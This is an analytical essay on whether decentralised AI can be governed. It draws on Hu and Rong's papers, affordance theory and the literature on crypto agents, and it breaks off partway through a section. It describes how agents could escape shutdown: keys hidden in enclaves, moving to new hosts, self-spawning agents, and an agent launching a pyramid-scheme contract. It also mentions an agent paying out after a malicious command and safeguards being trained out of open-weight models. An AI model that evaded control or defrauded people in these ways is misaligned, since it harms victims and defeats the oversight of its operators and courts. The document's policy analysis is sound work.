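# Can decentralised AI be governed?

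## What is decentralised AI, and what would governing it mean?

An AI system is decentralised when at least one of the things it needs is outside any single party's control. That can be the trained model, the training, the computing power, the software around the model, or the system's identity or ownership. Most AI in use today is centralised. With ChatGPT, for example, OpenAI owns the model, decides which machines it runs on, writes its instructions and can close a customer's account. A regulator who wants something changed can therefore contact OpenAI. Lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act on the assumption that such a company exists, so its duties fall on the companies that develop and deploy AI systems. With decentralised AI, a regulator may have nobody to contact, or may reach someone who cannot switch the system off.

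Hu, Rong and Tay (2025) pose the question in its current form in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*. In a summary published under the same title, Hu (2025) likens decentralised AI systems to a spreading virus, "unstoppable in the wild" and "ungovernable" in the conventional sense. A description of a talk on the same work, on the NYU Alumni video site, uses the stronger phrase "inherently ungovernable", though again only by traditional legal means. In a successor paper, *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong (2026) reject the claim that decentralised AI cannot be governed at all. They argue that rules addressed to a responsible person lose their effect, and that governing has to work through the design of the networks instead. How much of this is true depends partly on the technology and partly on what "unstoppable" and "govern" mean.

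### The building blocks

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which training has adjusted until the model gives useful answers. A company can keep that file on its own servers and sell answers from it, or it can publish the file. An open-weight model is one whose file anyone can download, copy, alter and run. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are well-known families of such models. The publisher cannot recall the copies, and people who download them can remove the publisher's safety measures. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) cites work in which a few hours of further training removed an open-weight model's safeguards entirely.

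A model on its own only turns an input into an output. To turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, which is software that supplies its instructions, memory, tools (such as a web browser or a payment account) and limits. The model proposes a step, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this loop repeats until the task is complete. Someone can therefore change what an agent does within hours by editing the harness, without any training. If the model runs on a company's servers, each turn of the loop requires a request to that company, and an account ban halts the agent instantly, as Hu and colleagues point out. An agent that runs on a downloaded open-weight model doesn't depend on the model's maker in this way.

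Money and rules can be stored on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep under common rules and that no single participant can rewrite. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, compare it to a public bulletin board where people can add notices but nobody can remove them. The computers that keep the ledger, called validators, follow a procedure for agreeing on the order of entries, so that everyone sees the same record and a valid entry eventually gets in even if some validators try to block it. To move funds from an account, the sender must sign the transfer with the account's private key, a secret number. Any person or program that holds the key controls the money, and there is no bank to appeal to.

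A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain and run by all of the blockchain's validators. Whoever deploys it can change or end it only if they wrote that power into it at the start. Every validator repeats every step of the computation, so users pay a fee for each step, and heavy work has to happen elsewhere. This makes large language models impractical to run on a blockchain. The blockchain can hold an AI agent's funds and some of its rules, while the model runs on ordinary hardware that somebody owns.

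Whoever controls a machine can normally read or alter anything running on it. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is meant to prevent this. It is a sealed part of a processor that neither the operating system nor the machine's administrator can look inside, so an agent that keeps its private key there also keeps it from the hardware's owner. Remote attestation lets outsiders check what is running in the enclave. The chip produces a signed statement, backed by the manufacturer's keys, that includes a fingerprint of the program's code, and anyone who knows the expected fingerprint can compare the two. Enclaves now work for AI with little loss of speed. Allen and colleagues report that, on Nvidia's chips, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters ran less than 7 per cent slower, and one with 70 billion slowed by almost nothing.

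An enclave's seal is designed to withstand hostile software, but an attacker with physical access to the machine can get round it. Users also have to trust the manufacturer, and design mistakes have leaked secrets from enclaves. Although an enclave hides a program from the machine's owner, the program still depends on the machine, and the operator can interrupt the enclave and restart it from an earlier saved state, which wipes its recent memory.

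The last piece is the decentralised compute network, known in the literature as DePIN. It is a market where many owners rent out their machines under a common protocol, usually for cryptocurrency. Akash and io.net are examples, and Akash has advertised average savings of 70 to 85 per cent against Amazon's cloud. The machines are connected over the public internet, so jobs that need constant traffic between them run slowly. Phala, another such network, combines rented machines with enclaves, so an owner can rent out a computer without being able to see what it is doing.

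### Six layers, each a matter of degree

Hu and Rong sort these technologies into six layers and place real systems along a scale in each.

| Layer | Centralised example | Decentralised example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Claude Mythos, which Anthropic offers only to selected organisations | Altered copies of Llama or Qwen that circulate on the model-sharing site Hugging Face |
| Training | Google's or Meta's own computing clusters | INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained on machines anyone could contribute |
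| Computing | Amazon's cloud | Phala's rented machines with secure enclaves |
| Harness | ChatGPT, where OpenAI sets the instructions and tools | ElizaOS, open-source agent software that anyone can copy and change |
| Identity | A business account with a named, verified operator | An anonymous agent with no traceable person behind it |
| Ownership | One company that can alter the system or shut it down | An agent that holds its own keys, with no override for anyone |

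Many arrangements fall between the extremes. For example, the owner may be a committee whose members must sign jointly, or thousands of token holders who vote.

Few systems sit at the right-hand end of every row. Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) argue in *Defining Decentralization* that a system is decentralised only with respect to something, so a claim that doesn't specify what is decentralised has no settled meaning. Their example is federated learning, in which many devices each train a model on their own data and send only the resulting updates to a central server, which combines them. Engineers often call this decentralised because the data never leaves the devices. But every device depends on one server, and the classic engineering diagram of networks shows a centralised network in the same way, as a star with a hub. Federated learning is therefore decentralised in its data and centralised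 in its coordination. Szeląg and colleagues also distinguish between distributing a system and decentralising it. A firm with data centres on five continents has distributed its machines but kept all its authority.

For example, about twenty separate participants, each with eight high-end Nvidia chips, trained the 72-billion-parameter language model Covenant-72B over the internet, according to *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI. Software on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work, coordinated them, and nobody needed permission to join. In April 2026 the developer, Covenant AI, left Bittensor. Three people managed the keys for the network's upgrades, and Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves controlled all three and had cut off payments to Covenant's part of the network. *'It is decentralization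 theatre'* (2026), published by The Block, reports that Steeves responded without addressing the accusations, so they remain one side's account. The three-person arrangement is not in dispute, though, and it made ownership much more centralised than training.

The agents that people cite as the most independent are uneven in the same way. In *Sovereign Agents*, a companion paper, Hu and Rong (2026) note that the social network X could at any time have suspended the account of Truth Terminal, a chatbot with cryptocurrency holdings and a large following. Freysa, an agent that guarded a prize fund, made decisions about the money that no human could override, but had no such independence in anything else. Hu and Rong place only Spore.fun, a platform on which agents pay for their own enclaves and launch further agents, close to the fully decentralised end. Giving an agent a wallet is not enough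 to put it there. Allen and colleagues point out that a wallet lets an agent pay for things without asking a human each time, but the people who run its servers can still shut them down.

Hu and Rong's two papers suggest different conclusions about systems that are only partly decentralised. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* argues that partial decentralisation adds up across layers until no single point of intervention can govern the whole, even if no layer is fully decentralised. *Sovereign Agents* describes an agent that gains protection from each layer but remains vulnerable to failure at any of them. If so, intervening at one centralised layer may be enough to reach the agent, provided the agent cannot replace that layer. Governability therefore depends heavily on how easily an agent, or the people behind it, can switch suppliers.

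### What "unstoppable" can mean

Calling an AI system "decentralised" can mean any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that no single party can end the system. Hu and Rong describe this in *Sovereign Agents* as "the practical absence of unilateral override power", and use the term "infrastructural hardness" for the degree to which the systems beneath an agent resist any one party's attempt to stop or change it. Parties acting together may still be able to stop such a system. For example, a large enough majority of validators can halt a smart contract that none of them could halt alone.

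A stronger claim is that no coalition likely to form can end the system. The Nakamoto coefficient, which blockchain researchers use, helps a little in assessing this claim. It is the smallest number of parties whose combined share is enough to take control, and researchers calculate it by adding the parties' shares, largest first, until the sum passes the threshold. In a network of 43 validators, for example, three might hold 25, 20 and 15 per cent and the other forty 1 per cent each. If control takes more than half, the coefficient is 3, because the two largest hold only 45 per cent and the third brings the total to 60. Szeląg and colleagues object that such counts ignore the relations between the parties, which matter more for governing. Three firms under one country's courts could easily form a coalition, while three firms in rival states may not form one at all, even though the coefficient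 is the same.

The strongest claim is that nobody can end the system, even if everyone involved wanted to. Hardly any system literally meets this description, because a running agent needs a powered machine, a network connection and usually money, and the people who supply these could in principle all withdraw them. Writers who describe an agent as having "no kill switch" are making the narrower claim that nobody built in a way to stop it.

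Whether decentralised AI can be stopped also depends on which part of it someone wants to stop. Anyone running a copy of an open-weight model can switch that copy off in a second, but no one can collect every copy of the file. An agent may end before the network of rented machines it runs on, or survive the network's shutdown if someone saved its memory and keys elsewhere. Showing that a file or smart contract is permanent therefore does not show that an agent using it is permanent.

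### What governing can aim at

Ending a system is one aim of governing among several. Suppose someone launches an agent that sells fake investments on social media, pays for its machines out of the proceeds and keeps its key in an enclave. Those who govern could try to do any of the following:

- prevent it, so that nobody launches such an agent in the first place;
- deter it, by giving people who might launch one a reason not to;
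- slow it, by making each step dearer or more laborious, so that it reaches fewer victims in a month;
- confine it, for example by closing its social media accounts and having exchanges refuse its coins;
- attribute it, by finding out who launched it or at least which agent did what;
- compensate the victims, out of the launcher's assets, an insurance policy or a common fund;
- terminate it.

Hu and Rong work from a shorter list, the four classical aims of criminal justice: retribution, deterrence, incapacitation and rehabilitation. They argue that decentralised AI defeats all four. Their main illustration is Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts for hiding the origin of cryptocurrency, which kept running after a Dutch court sent one of its developers to prison. But they also cite research finding that US sanctions sharply reduced the money passing through Tornado Cash because intermediaries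 complied, even though the contracts stayed intact. The sanctions did not terminate Tornado Cash, but they did a good deal to slow and confine it. Hu and Rong's list omits those two aims, so this partial success cannot be counted under it.

One of these aims can succeed where another fails because they act on different people at different times. Prevention acts before launch, on model developers and would-be operators. Confinement acts on the businesses that an agent deals with, and compensation needs only a source of money. None of them requires access to the running program. Email spam is a precedent. Nobody has ended it, but filters keep most of it away from most readers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that people can lose it at a lower level and keep it at a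 higher one. For example, a city that cannot switch off the fraudulent agent may still protect its residents' savings.

The aims partly depend on each other, though. If nobody can attribute the act, deterrence weakens and compensation from the wrongdoer becomes impossible. Confinement without termination has to be maintained indefinitely, since the agent could exploit the first lapse. Slowing an agent helps only where harm accumulates gradually. If an agent could cause a catastrophe in a single act, reducing the rate of attempts would offer little protection, and governance would have to rely mainly on prevention or termination.

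## Can the design of a technology make control impossible?

Calling an agent unstoppable because it has no kill switch is an argument from its design. Scholars have long disagreed about how far a thing's design determines what people can do with it. Their central term is "affordance", which means what a thing makes possible, easy, hard or impossible for a particular user in a particular setting.

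### What a thing affords, and to whom

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the noun "affordance". *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book on visual perception, defines the affordances of an environment as what it offers an animal, for good or ill. A pond's surface supports a water bug but not a horse. People can sit on a ledge at knee height, so a ledge that suits an adult may be too high for a child. An affordance therefore depends on both the object and the user. It is also a matter of fact, because people could sit on the ledge even if nobody wanted to.

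Many affordances also depend on things far from the object. Gibson writes that a postbox lets someone send a letter only "in a community with a postal system". Similarly, an agent's cryptocurrency wallet lets the agent pay for things only while validators process its transfers and somebody accepts the coins.

Gibson also observes that people can see through a glass wall but not walk through it, while the reverse is true of a cloth curtain. Technologies can likewise resist different kinds of control. A smart contract with no built-in way to change it resembles the glass wall. An enclave on a rented computer is more like the curtain, because the computer's owner cannot look inside but can still cut the power.

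Donald Norman brought the term "affordance" into design in 1988 and later regretted how designers used it. In *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)*, Norman (1999) wrote that he should have said "perceived affordance", because what users believe they can do often differs from what they can do. People may think an action is possible when it is not, or impossible when it is. Gibson mentions adults who walk into closed glass doors, and an experiment in which many infants patted a sturdy sheet of glass laid over a drop but still would not crawl onto it. A regulator could make either mistake with decentralised AI, by ordering a shutdown that nobody can carry out or by not attempting one that would have worked.

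Norman also distinguishes physical constraints, which make an action impossible, from conventions, which people can break if they accept the consequences. Writing about blockchains can blur this distinction. In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that a validator cannot selectively censor a smart contract "without violating protocol rules", and that one who refused certain transactions would face economic penalties. On that description, a validator can refuse but would lose money. By contrast, the processor in a machine with an enclave gives the machine's owner no ordinary way to read the agent's key, however willing the owner is to pay or to obey a court.

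Sociologists used affordances to settle a different dispute. Technological determinists hold that a technology's features fix its effects on society. Radical constructivists reply that the features alone fix very little, because the effects depend on how people interpret and use the technology. *Technologies, Texts and Affordances* (Hutchby, 2001) takes a middle position and supports it by reinterpreting some of the constructivists' own case studies. It argues that an artefact's material both constrains and enables people, however they interpret it. For example, people may regard a blockchain as a bank or as a casino, but either way they can't spend from an account without its key. The key doesn't determine whether any shop will accept the coins, though.

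In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) proposed that artefacts request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or allow actions, rather than simply affording them or not. The verbs are metaphors for how strongly a design promotes or prevents an action. A sign-up page requests a phone number if people can skip the box, and demands one if they can't. Fees discourage heavy computation on a blockchain, an enclave refuses the machine's owner access to the enclave's memory, and an open-weight file allows almost any alteration.

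How strongly a technology's design influences what people do with it depends on who is using it. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis named three conditions: perception (what someone knows about the technology's functions), dexterity (their skill and ability to operate it) and legitimacy (how far culture and institutions support them in using it). A technician standing beside a server has the dexterity to switch it off but may lack the authority, while a judge with that authority may not know which building the server is in.

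### Laws, prices, protocols and cables

Even when nobody can command a system directly, other things limit what it does. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig counts four regulators: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning the built environment or, online, the software and hardware. *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) illustrates them with children's access to pornography. In a physical shop, the law forbids selling it to children, people shun sellers who do, and the price puts it out of many children's reach. Online, the code is different, so the same laws and norms have a different effect.

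Architecture can constrain people who would ignore a written rule. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, which introduces a debate on Lessig's work, compares a speed limit with a speed bump. The bump slows drivers who would ignore the limit, but it also slows ambulances. Lessig argued that government should push the internet's architecture towards a form that is easier to regulate, not that whoever writes the code is beyond government's reach. In a passage that appears in *What things regulate?*, a paper that applies his scheme, he calls the four constraints distinct but interdependent, since each can support or oppose the others.

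In *Is Decentralized AI Governable?*, Hu and Rong use the same scheme to reach a stronger conclusion. They write that architecture is "the only modality with direct regulatory purchase" on decentralised AI. Law cannot reach pseudonymous operators spread across several countries. Norms cannot constrain a program that has no reputation to lose, and prices influence an agent only if someone writes the incentives into the protocol.

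These reasons are good when the target of regulation is the agent or its hidden operator, but much weaker when it is the machine owners, chip makers and exchanges around the agent. These have addresses, bills and reputations, so law, norms and markets can all affect them. Hu and Rong accept much of this. Their paper says that governments can still address the builders of the underlying systems, and *Sovereign Agents* lists agents' economic dependencies as possible points of leverage. The word "direct" is therefore important in their claim, because indirect pressure can also end an agent.

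Two writers on networks explain why a system without a centre still contains control. In Hu and Rong's summary, Alexander Galloway's *Protocol: How Control Exists after Decentralization* (2004) argues that power in such a network works through the protocol, the shared rules that a machine must follow to take part. The internet scholar Laura DeNardis looks at physical and organisational control points, such as routing, technical standards and the places where networks connect.

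The two accounts have different consequences for governing. Galloway, writing with Eugene Thacker, calls control in networks "anonymous and non-human". A government cannot summon a protocol, but it can summon the company that runs an interconnection point. Showing that a network controls its members therefore does not show that a state can control the network. To do so, the state would have to find and influence the people who run or maintain the relevant part, or change the rules built into the network.

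### What makes infrastructure hard

Hu and Rong name six properties that contribute to infrastructural hardness, the resistance that an agent's underlying systems offer to any one party:

- **Decentralisation of execution:** how many machines run the program, and how widely they are spread.
- **Cryptographic self-custody:** whether the agent alone controls its keys, credentials and funds.
- **Protocol-mediated governance:** whether changing the system's settings takes agreement across the network or just one party's decision.
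- **Economic resilience:** whether the agent can pay to continue without relying on any single provider.
- **Code immutability:** whether anyone can alter the program after its launch.
- **Path dependency:** how far earlier choices restrict later changes, for example because too much other software relies on an old contract for anyone to replace it.

Hu and Rong give no way to measure these properties or weigh them against each other, so one system is clearly harder than another only if it does better on at least one of them and worse on none. Code immutability is a fact about the software that an engineer can check, but economic resilience depends on the price of the agent's coins and on what machine owners charge, and either can change overnight without anyone touching the code. Hardness can also hurt the agent, because nobody can repair faults in a program that can't be altered.

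Their most important claim is that an agent's resistance to control comes from its position in an arrangement of infrastructure, not from the agent itself. They therefore call its sovereignty, meaning its freedom from being overridden, derivative and "a relational property". An agent on an ordinary company cloud has low hardness "regardless of the AI's sophistication", while a crude program that follows fixed rules can be very hard to stop if it runs on a major blockchain.

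A change to the infrastructure therefore changes the agent's position, even if nobody touches the agent. Hu and Rong conclude that measures that cannot reach the infrastructure will not reach the agent, but measures that modify the infrastructure may affect every agent that runs on it. Governments can thus target the infrastructure, but a measure against one harmful agent can also affect many harmless ones.

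### The same agent in three places

Suppose the agent from the previous section that sells fake investments on social media has a cryptocurrency wallet and uses an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, compressed to fit on a Mac Mini (an example of home hardware from Hu and Rong). Its deployer could run the same model and harness in a company's cloud, on a computer at home, or in an enclave on a stranger's rented machine.

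| | Company cloud account | Home computer | Enclave on a rented machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The agent** | Can run day and night and spend money, but cannot reliably hide its key from the company | Can run without a cloud account, but stops if the power fails and cannot hide its key from the deployer | Can keep its key to itself and prove to outsiders which code it runs |
| **The deployer** | Can edit, pause or delete the agent while the account is open | Can do anything, including pull the plug | Can do only what the launched code permits |
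| **The machine's owner** | The company can suspend the account and copy the data | Usually the deployer, with the same powers | A stranger can switch the machine off, but cannot read the agent's memory or take its money |
| **A court** | Can order the company to stop the agent and hand over its records | Has to find the home first, and can then have the machine and key seized | Can order the owner to switch off the machine if it can find it, but may find nobody able to surrender the key |

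The cloud account is the easiest case for a court, provided the company is within the court's jurisdiction. The company knows which machine the customer is using and can stop it, and a court order gives it the authority to do so. The company then has what Davis calls perception, dexterity and legitimacy. By suspending the account, it can stop even a very capable agent that acts for weeks without instructions.

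When an agent runs on a home computer, the court's difficulty is mostly in finding it. No cloud company has a record of the job, and Hu and Rong point out that no scheme that monitors centralised computing can detect such use. Investigators would have to trace the agent through its payments, social media accounts or internet connection. Once they found the right address, the rest would be fairly easy, because the machine, the deployer and probably the key would all be there.

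With an enclave, different people hold these powers. The machine's owner can switch it off but may not know that the rented job is a fraud. The deployer knows about the fraud but may be unable to change the agent or spend its money. A court can compel both of them to act and still not recover the victims' funds. It may be able to stop this copy of the agent, but a second copy with access to the same key could carry on elsewhere.

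Ranking the three settings from easiest to hardest to control leaves out important differences. The home computer may be the hardest for a court to find, but once found it is as easy to stop as the cloud server. Small choices by the deployer matter too. If the enclaved agent's code includes a stop command that the deployer can sign, the deployer can end the agent at any time, and a court can order the deployer to do so. Without such a command, the same chip protects the agent from its deployer.

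### From "designed to resist" to "cannot be controlled"

The best-known argument that designers can build power into things is Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who shaped much of New York's roads and parks, built some two hundred low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses off his parkways, which kept people who relied on buses, many of them poor or black, away from the beaches. Winner took the story from a biography of Moses, whose author got it partly from one of Moses's engineers.

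*Do Politics have Artefacts?* (Joerges, 1999) calls Winner's story about Moses's bridges counterfactual. Buses could reach the beaches by other roads. Some later retellings made the parkways the only route, a detail Winner never gave. The episode shows how much a design's effect can depend on what surrounds it. Even if Moses intended to exclude people and every bridge was too low for a bus, the bridges could keep them out only if there was no other way in. In *Scams Cannot Be Busted* (1999), Joerges answered two critics by denying that he had set out to disprove Winner's account, so the episode doesn't show that designs have no political effects.

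Inferring "cannot be controlled" from "designed to resist control" has the same weakness, though it isn't always wrong. Design does remove some options. No fine or prison sentence can make a deployer produce an agent's key that they never had. Joerges reports the common-sense view that anyone who doubts a wall can stop people will end up with a bleeding head, then asks what happens if that person has a tank. Similarly, an enclave keeps out the machine's owner, who has only the usual software, but a laboratory with the chip on its bench has better tools and may get in.

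People who draw this inference also tend to conflate different kinds of control. Hu and Rong examine the layers beneath an agent and find that at each one the operator "lacks the technical capacity to comply with content-based orders". The cable company cannot filter encrypted traffic, and the machine's owner cannot inspect the enclave. But a court could order the owner to switch off a particular machine, or a government could ban rented enclaves altogether, and neither order would require anyone to inspect the content. The ban would also stop honest users from using rented enclaves to keep medical or business data private, which may be a good reason not to impose it. In that case the agent would keep running because controlling it would do too much harm, even though control was possible.

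Hu and Rong reply that if someone removes one copy of an agent, the code can run again elsewhere without anybody's permission, and that an agent under pressure on a company cloud can move to home hardware or a rented machine. This is their strongest point against relying on shutdowns. But some person or program has to hold a copy of the agent, have access to its key and its money, and find a new host. If a person moves the agent, authorities may be able to enforce the law against them. If the agent moves itself, its harness needs the right tools and somebody has to accept its payment. The design makes a move possible, but whether it succeeds depends on the circumstances at the time.

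Designs also change. In a chapter title in *Code version 2.0* (2006), Lessig asks, "Is the Way It Is the Way It Must Be?" Hu and Rong write that today's decentralised systems are built on the view that any capacity for intervention is a weakness to eliminate, but that this reflects design choices, "not a technical necessity". Future networks could include ways to intervene. That would do little about smart contracts that are already running and cannot be changed, and developers who dislike the new networks could keep using the old ones.

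A well-formed affordance claim names a user, an action and a setting. For example, engineers can test the claim "The owner of this machine cannot read the agent's key with ordinary software" by examining the chip and the code. Such claims can show that a particular order would be futile, or that a deployer loses a power when an agent moves from a cloud account to an enclave. "Nobody can stop this agent" names no setting and covers every possible user. Supporting it requires evidence about the material context, meaning the hardware, energy, networks, services, money and people that the agent needs. The evidence must show who supplies these, who else could, and what all of them would do under pressure. Norman told designers who argued about what users would do to go out and watch them, and the same method applies to finding out what machine owners do when they face a court order.

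An agent's financial context can greatly affect how long it can run. Suppose the enclaved agent holds coins worth $20,000, earns nothing and pays $50 a day for its machine. It can run for 400 days. If at the start the coins lose half their value and nervous machine owners double their prices, the same coins will last only 100 days, even though the model, harness, enclave and key are unchanged.

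## What is the strongest case that it cannot be governed?

The most careful argument that decentralised AI cannot be governed starts from how laws work. An authority communicates a rule to someone who can understand it and change their behaviour, which Hu and Rong call "normative address". Fines and prison sentences work this way, and so do licences, safety tests before release and duties to build privacy into a product. Regulating before launch therefore doesn't solve the problem Hu and Rong raise, because those rules also need an addressee.

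Their argument in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* runs roughly as follows:

1. Existing AI governance relies on normative address.
2. Normative address works only if there is an identifiable addressee, others can detect whether the addressee complies, some authority has jurisdiction over the addressee, and compliance changes what the system does.
3. Decentralisation can remove each of these conditions. It can leave no responsible person to address (the accountability gap), or leave one who cannot change or stop the running system (the incapacitation gap).
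4. Either gap is enough to defeat normative address.
5. No layer of a system has to be fully decentralised for this to happen, because partial decentralisation in several layers adds up.
6. Normative address therefore cannot govern decentralised AI.

To conclude from this that nothing can govern decentralised AI, one must also assume that normative address is the only way to govern. Hu and Rong reject that assumption. They write that their argument does not make decentralised AI "ungovernable in any absolute sense", and they propose building rules into the networks instead. In *Sovereign Agents*, they also call it "premature" to conclude that governance is impossible.

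### How the four conditions could fail

Anyone can copy an open-weight model under a pseudonym, alter it and launch it through smart contracts, so the authorities have a wallet address but no name. Courts have experimented with sending legal papers to these addresses in the form of NFTs (unique tokens recorded on a blockchain). Even if the papers arrive, a court cannot imprison the wallet's owner without knowing who that is.

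Enclaves make detection harder. Researchers already struggle to explain why a language model gives a particular answer, but a company that runs one on its own servers can at least record its inputs and outputs. Hu and Rong point out that an enclave prevents even the machine's administrator from observing the computation. However, it does not conceal the results. An agent that sells fake investments has to show them to buyers, who can complain, and police can establish fraud without seeing the agent's computation. An enclave mostly hides plans, so it hampers prevention more than detection after the event.

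Bitcoin miners moved abroad after China banned mining in 2021, and Hu and Rong expect decentralised AI to leave a jurisdiction in the same way when its government applies pressure. Moving works only while some other country tolerates decentralised AI, and the government it left keeps its authority over any people, machines and exchanges that stay behind.

Hu and Rong regard the last condition, that compliance changes the system, as the most fundamental. A deployer who has neither a stop command nor the agent's key cannot meet it, even if they want to obey a court order.

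### The two gaps

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. People build and operate these machines but cannot foresee or control what they will do, so blaming those people seems unfair. Hu and Rong say their accountability gap is more radical, because there is no responsible agent at all. *Sovereign Agents* describes how this can happen even when many people are involved. The cable company is not responsible for what travels over the internet, the internet provider for blockchain transactions, or the owner of a rented machine for what happens inside an enclave. Each has a reasonable excuse, and the AI agent running on top of these services is not a legal person.

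The phrase "no responsible agent" overstates most cases, though. Somebody launched the pseudonymous agent, and that person is responsible even if nobody can find them. The phrase fits better when agents launch other agents. Hu and Rong report that Spore.fun has produced five generations of offspring, and the person who launched the first generation neither chose nor approved the fifth. Engineering can't settle whether that person should still be held responsible for the fifth, because that is a question about what the law ought to be.

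The incapacitation gap arises when the authorities find someone to act against, but doing so does not stop the system. Hu and Rong's example is Tornado Cash, which kept running after one of its developers went to prison. They argue that either gap is enough to prevent governance, because governing a system through rules requires both a person to receive the rules and a connection between that person and the system.

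One proposal addresses the first gap but may leave the second open. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Salib and Goldstein, 2026) recommends an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The company would hold the resources that the AIs need, and the law could hold its human owners accountable. Hu and Rong welcome this as an answer to the accountability gap but object that penalising the owners would not halt agents whose models, machines and keys lie outside the owners' control. The objection is weaker if the A-corp owns the resources its agents need, because a court could then seize them.

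An earlier version of the case, by Hu, Rong and Tay, lists four "invalidities" of existing law. As Hu and Rong summarise them:

- **Territorial:** agents operate on borderless networks, so no nation's laws fully apply.
- **Technical:** the architecture resists outside control by design.
- **Enforcement:** regulators may identify and punish the people who launched an agent and still be unable to stop it.
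- **Accountability:** agents are not legal persons, so they cannot bear legal duties.

Enforcement invalidity is close to what Hu and Rong later called the incapacitation gap. Accountability invalidity differs from the accountability gap, and on its own it does little to show that decentralised AI cannot be governed. Nobody can sue a car or a dog, but courts hold the driver or owner liable. An agent's lack of legal personhood becomes a serious obstacle only when courts cannot reach the people behind it either.

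### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* that blockchains give agents ways to do damage that ordinary money does not. They begin with four properties of blockchains: generally no authority can freeze an account, nobody can reverse a completed transaction, accounts are pseudonymous, and smart contracts guarantee payment, so strangers can trade without trusting each other.

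Marino and Juels illustrate three new routes to harm with the example of an operator who tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The first route, which they call autonomy, is that nobody can easily remove the contract, so it may keep taking victims' money after the agent has gone. The second, anonymity, is that investigators may be unable to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell whether a human or an AI wrote it, which makes it hard to know how common such schemes are. The third, automaticity, is that the agent can recruit helpers by publishing a contract that pays anyone who completes a task. The helpers need not trust the agent or know that it is an AI.

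Some of the conditions that could make AI ungovernable already exist. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent someone cryptocurrency tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had given it a malicious command. Both cases show how costly it is to give an error-prone system access to payments that no bank can reverse, but in neither case did people try and fail to stop the agent.

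The pyramid scheme shows that harm can continue even after the authorities switch off the agent, because the agent has left behind a program that runs without it. The argument about the two gaps leaves this problem out. Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", the ability to act on perception and learning instead of following fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", which is resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. Today's AI agents have a good deal of the first, and smart contracts have the second. Tornado Cash therefore shows that a fixed program can keep running after its developer is punished, but it is weaker evidence that a language model on a rented machine could do so. However, an agent can write a smart contract, which has the execution autonomy the agent lacks.

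Marino and Juels also list weaknesses in their own case. Exchanges that turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money can identify customers, and the issuers of some stablecoins (cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value, usually against the dollar) can freeze those coins. The public ledger sometimes reveals who is behind a pseudonym. Users of Ethereum, the largest smart-contract blockchain, have reversed its history at least once, and some contracts contain escape hatches. Marino and Juels accept that these gaps make the harms milder, and many of their proposed defences rely on such gaps. They also warn that agents could learn to avoid strict exchanges and use lax ones.

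### Does defeating one way of governing defeat governing?

Hu and Rong's argument is more convincing if authorities have to address the agent's developer, deployer or operator, but authorities often address somebody else. A court that cannot find a debtor can still order the bank to freeze the debtor's account. This is also normative address, because the bank is identifiable and falls under the court's jurisdiction, the court can check whether it complied, and its compliance has an effect.

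Hu and Rong accept that authorities can still address the people who build the infrastructure. Their own remedy depends on this, because somebody has to persuade or compel those people to adopt new network rules. So the sixth step of the argument is too broad. It would be more accurate to conclude that authorities cannot reliably govern decentralised AI by addressing the people who launch or operate it.

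That would still be a serious loss. Many AI laws place duties on developers and deployers, who usually know what a system is for and can correct it without shutting it down. A machine owner who knows nothing about the program in the enclave can only shut it down.

### If nobody can stop the agent, does deterrence fail?

Hu and Rong argue that the incapacitation gap makes deterrence ineffective. Their reason is that Tornado Cash operated no differently after its developer was imprisoned. But deterrence is aimed at people who have not yet acted, so the continued operation of the old contracts doesn't show whether the prison sentence deterred anyone. To find that out, researchers would have to look at whether other developers later abandoned similar projects, added controls, moved abroad or hid their names.

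Suppose a fraudster expects an agent to earn $50,000 and regards a conviction as equivalent to losing $1 million. If the fraudster puts the chance of conviction at 10 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000 and launching the agent isn't worthwhile. At 2 per cent, the expected loss is $20,000 and the launch is worthwhile. The chance of identifying the fraudster affects this calculation directly, while the ability to switch the agent off affects it only indirectly, since an agent that runs for longer may earn more. The accountability gap is therefore the main threat to deterrence.

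The incapacitation gap removes one kind of leverage. After launch, a prosecutor cannot offer the fraudster a lighter sentence for calling off the agent, because the fraudster can no longer stop it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Self-Sovereign Agent* that legal risk may not deter people who act from curiosity, ideology or malice, particularly when launching an agent is cheap.

The Tornado Cash case also contradicts Hu and Rong's claim that all four aims of criminal justice fail together. A court punished one of its developers, so retribution was possible. Retribution fails when nobody can find the culprit, which is the other gap. All four aims could fail at once only if both gaps occurred in the same case.

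### Can one closed layer make up for several open ones?

Hu and Rong argue that partial decentralisation accumulates because the layers combine freely. A deployer can take an open-weight model, alter a copied harness and run both on rented machines under a pseudonym. They argue that the agent does not need to start out that way, as long as the option exists and is getting cheaper.

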